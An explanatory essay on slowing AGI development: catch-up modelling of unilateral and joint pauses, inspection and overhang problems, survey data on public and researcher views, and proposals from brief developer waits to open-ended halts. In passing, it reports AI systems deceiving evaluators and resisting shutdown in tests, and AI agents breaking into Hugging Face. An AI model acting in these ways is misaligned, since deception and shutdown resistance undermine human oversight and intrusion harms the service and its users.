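If only one company or country slows down, another may get AGI first. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets about 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of discoveries to copy. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research has a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

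*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is how many times faster copying is than the follower's own research when the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 13%, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

The leader can therefore pause alone for almost a year without losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause by the leader cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint one-year pause cuts it to 27%. For a delay this short, safety research done during the pause reduces the risk much more than easing the rivalry does. If the leader pauses alone for longer, the follower overtakes it, so a longer pause requires cooperation.

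Those percentages are based on the assumption that all danger ends when the first country reaches AI that matches top experts, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. Without that assumption, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe instead of 7%. Even if the leading country develops AI safely, that may help little if a careless country behind it continues its own development.

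Some national rules could make the world less safe. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk, or a rule that companies must do research with older models, lowers the leader's risk but raises global risk. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when AI is very powerful and the follower can catch up.

A joint pause avoids this problem only if each country can detect cheating in time to respond. An overhang makes that harder, because computing power keeps growing while both sides wait. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. If it had as much computing power as the leader from the beginning, it would need 4.4 months.

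The less time countries have to respond to cheating, the more inspection they need to deter it. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These figures depend on payoffs Gan invented, so they are not forecasts. But a long joint pause will become harder to enforce if chips keep accumulating, and the overhang then becomes a bigger danger than a rival who openly races ahead.

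A badly designed pause can combine these harms. If one country limits only its largest training runs, foreign rivals can catch up while its own companies keep improving their algorithms. If the limit is then repealed suddenly, those companies can use all their accumulated gains at once. AI Impacts suggests a limit that rises gradually. In the ten-year example, a limit that rose fourfold every year after the ban would hold growth to its old pace for another ten years, until companies were using all the available computing power. An agreement also needs a plan in case it collapses. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's group proposes destroying any computing power built after a deal between the US and China if the deal breaks down, so that neither country could use it to race.

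## Who wants AI slowed, and how a delay could be brought about

In surveys, most Americans say AI is developing too fast, while AI researchers have been more evenly divided. The questions are mostly about the current pace of AI, so the answers are only indirect evidence of when people would like AGI to arrive.

### What researchers and the public prefer

In the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". Of the respondents, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more chose faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%).

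Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". That removes the worry about a rival getting ahead, so some of the 35% might oppose a slowdown that applied only to their own country.

University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Four in ten said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible, while 29% said they should (Tech Brew, 2025). Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so most of those who opposed haste did not think AI was harmful overall.

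*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. That is well above the 35% of 2023, but the questions differ too much to show whether researchers have become more cautious. "Slowing or stopping" also covers a wide range of views, from wanting a six-month delay to wanting AI never to advance again.

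Americans in general more clearly favour slowing AI down. In a poll of US adults reported in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The pollster's own account, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Many people who say "too fast" may be thinking of jobs. One truck driver in Minnesota feared losing work to self-driving trucks, which could happen long before AGI.

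CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 American adults in which 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. The wording may explain much of the difference. An imaginary button would presumably stop AI in every country at once, without inspectors, so it could appeal to people who would reject a real ban.

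Blue Rose also asked about the futures AI companies hope for, and found that 65% of respondents opposed a world without work, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Delaying AGI from 2030 to 2070 would not satisfy someone who would object to it even if everything went as its makers intended.

### Why "slower" rarely means 2070

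Someone who wants slower progress now may still want AGI within ten years. The length of the delay depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how far away AGI was before it. The table starts at the end of 2026 and is based on a fixed amount of work remaining before AGI.

| AGI at today's pace | At three quarters of the pace | At half the pace | Pace that would put AGI in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 7% of today's |
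| End of 2040 | 2045 | 2054 | 32% |
| End of 2050 | 2058 | 2074 | 55% |

Delaying AGI until 2070 would require four decades of near-standstill if it would otherwise come in 2029, but only roughly halving the pace if it would otherwise come in 2050. Two people can therefore give a pollster the same answer about slowing AI while having dates forty years apart in mind.

These slowdowns all last until AGI arrives, but Grace and colleagues asked about only five years. At half the pace, developers would do two and a half years' work in that time, so AGI would arrive at most two and a half years later. A researcher who answered "somewhat slower" in 2023 probably wanted a delay of a year or two.

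### Proposals from months to decades

The mildest proposal is the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks only for tools. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would make developers wait two or three months at certain points. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence until 2040, and others want an indefinite halt.

| Proposal | How it would slow AI | Time it would buy |
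|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Develops the means for a slowdown without starting one | None directly |
| Amodei's plan | Repeated waits of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Months, or a few years if there are many waits |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Slower research | Roughly eight to ten years |
| Open-ended halt | No more capable AI until it is safe enough | A few years to several decades |

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their number had grown from 1,171 to 1,386 by September.

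The statement would gain time only if the tools were ready before anyone needed them. If the tools take three years to develop and companies automate AI research in 2027, they will come too late. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement but wanted laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

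METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so a review of that kind would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The company could presumably keep working with its older models in the meantime, so the real delay would be shorter than the wait.

A fixed wait matters more as AI research speeds up. If a new generation of models takes a year, a three-month wait adds a quarter to that time. If a generation takes one month, the same wait makes it take four. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before, as in the accelerating loop described earlier. Ten generations would then take about 35 months without waits and 65 months with them, and most of the added time would come when AI was changing fastest.

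*AI 2040: Plan A* aims for a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. If superintelligence would otherwise come two years after Lifland and colleagues' August median dates for an Automated Coder, waiting until 2040 would delay it by eight to ten years. The 2040 date is for superintelligence, so AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work could arrive earlier.

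An open-ended pause lasts until some condition is met. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security are in a much better state. The length of such a pause depends on how quickly safety research advances. Suppose it begins at the end of 2026 and ends when the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 30% to 3%. The pause would last just over three years if safety work halves the remaining risk every year, and about ten years if it removes a fifth each year. At 5% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes before AGI exists, it would last about 45 years, until 2071.

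Of these proposals, only an open-ended halt could plausibly delay AGI until 2070 if it would otherwise arrive soon. Even with such a halt, Christiano's condition would allow AI to advance much sooner if safety research went well.

### What an enforceable delay needs

A legal limit has to apply to something people can measure. A limit on the pace of progress, like the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, would be hard to enforce. METR's estimate of the company's speed-up was so uncertain that if a law had banned more than doubling the pace, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it.

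The computing power used in a training run is easier to count, but a fixed cap on it becomes weaker as algorithms improve, so lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. If better algorithms double what companies get from the same computing power each year, then after five years a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run 32 times as large would have when the cap was set.

Amodei's wait also needs a definition of "much stronger". Without one, a company could make a series of small improvements, none large enough to require a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait, but they would still need a score that developers could not easily manipulate.

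Someone then has to check that developers keep to the limit. *Pacing the Frontier* mentions existing efforts to monitor frontier model releases, but a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it. Outside evaluators have begun to look inside companies, but so far only by invitation and with restrictions on what they can examine or publish. Amodei's resident evaluators might see more, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring them.

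A government can enforce a limit within its own country by fining companies or withdrawing their permission to operate. If breaking the limit is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors would catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $20 billion to deter it. Companies can also slow down voluntarily. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time, and its competitors may not pause.

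Enforcement abroad is the least developed part of plans for a delay. The US and China have no agreement to limit AI development, and each government suspects the other. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of pausing, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". In September, the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A freeze would preserve the American lead, which gives China some reason for suspicion.

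Two countries may both prefer joint restraint and still press ahead with AI because each expects the other to do so. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to let AI start improving itself when another party faces the same choice. Conitzer argues that people still lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. Parties that can't agree on what happens when one of them starts first will find it hard to agree on the value of restraint.

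Experts are pessimistic about agreements between governments. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented under *Pacing the Frontier* that the effort will work only if it is international, and could make things worse if done badly.

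Countries would also have to agree on when a delay ends. A fixed date is simple, but it could come before AI is safe. A safety condition avoids that problem, but countries that disagree about the dangers will also disagree about whether anyone has met it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explores which conditions would be sufficient for development to resume. Companies already have conditions that a model must meet before release, but meeting one of them doesn't show that continuing is safe. The paper suggests starting by surveying AI experts in the US and China about which risks they see and which ways of addressing each risk look most promising. According to the paper, many of the answers would probably contradict each other today, but experts would agree more as the risks become clearer. Until then, negotiators could agree to a short, renewable delay. Neither side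 would have to accept an indefinite halt, but either could end the delay by refusing to renew it.

### The case against a delay

Opponents of regulation argue that early rules would sacrifice many of AI's potential benefits. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of voters, gives their example that AI could let small businesses operate on a scale once possible only for large firms. Supporters reply that AI already deceives evaluators and resists shutdown in controlled tests, and that failures people can manage today would be intolerable in AI that runs critical infrastructure.

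The proposals differ enormously in how much of AGI's benefit they would give up. Suppose AGI would stop nearly all deaths, but launching it now would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. The earlier break-even formula then implies that people alive today gain from a 90-day delay if it cuts that risk by more than about 0.15 percentage points. A ten-year delay, during which about 8% of them would die, would have to cut it by about seven points. Someone who thinks safety research is slow could therefore support Amodei's wait and reject *AI 2040: Plan A* without contradiction.

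The Trump administration's main objection is that a slowdown would give China an advantage. This objection is strongest against a long American slowdown with no agreement, and weaker against a pause of two or three months by a country whose lead is longer than that. Competition with China doesn't seem to be most Americans' main concern. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control. But voters who give competition a lower priority could be wrong about what would happen if China took the lead.

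Critics also suspect the motives of the companies asking for rules. According to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. If the required assessments and evaluators cost each developer $50 million a year, the expense would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its September 2026 rate, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $100 million.

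The charge applies more to the fixed costs of Amodei's plan than to the wait. While a company waits to use its strongest model, its competitors catch up. The wait would protect the leader only if competitors had to wait as long when they reached the same level, or if the government stopped them from reaching it. A law could exempt small developers from most of the costs, but a small developer that trained a very powerful model would be as dangerous as a large one.

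People who expect AGI in 2040 or later object that a delay would give up a lot to guard against a distant danger. If the LEAP experts are right about 2050, *AI 2040: Plan A* would hold back something that was not going to arrive by then anyway. How much harm this would do depends on what the rules limit. A cap on training runs would apply at once and could hold back useful medical or office software for years. A limit that applied only when AI made research five times as fast would do very little harm if AI was still far from that point.

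Sceptics therefore have much less reason to oppose a limit tied to automated research than to oppose a cap on computing power. But AI might reach the limit months before regulators noticed, as may have happened with Anthropic's own threshold.
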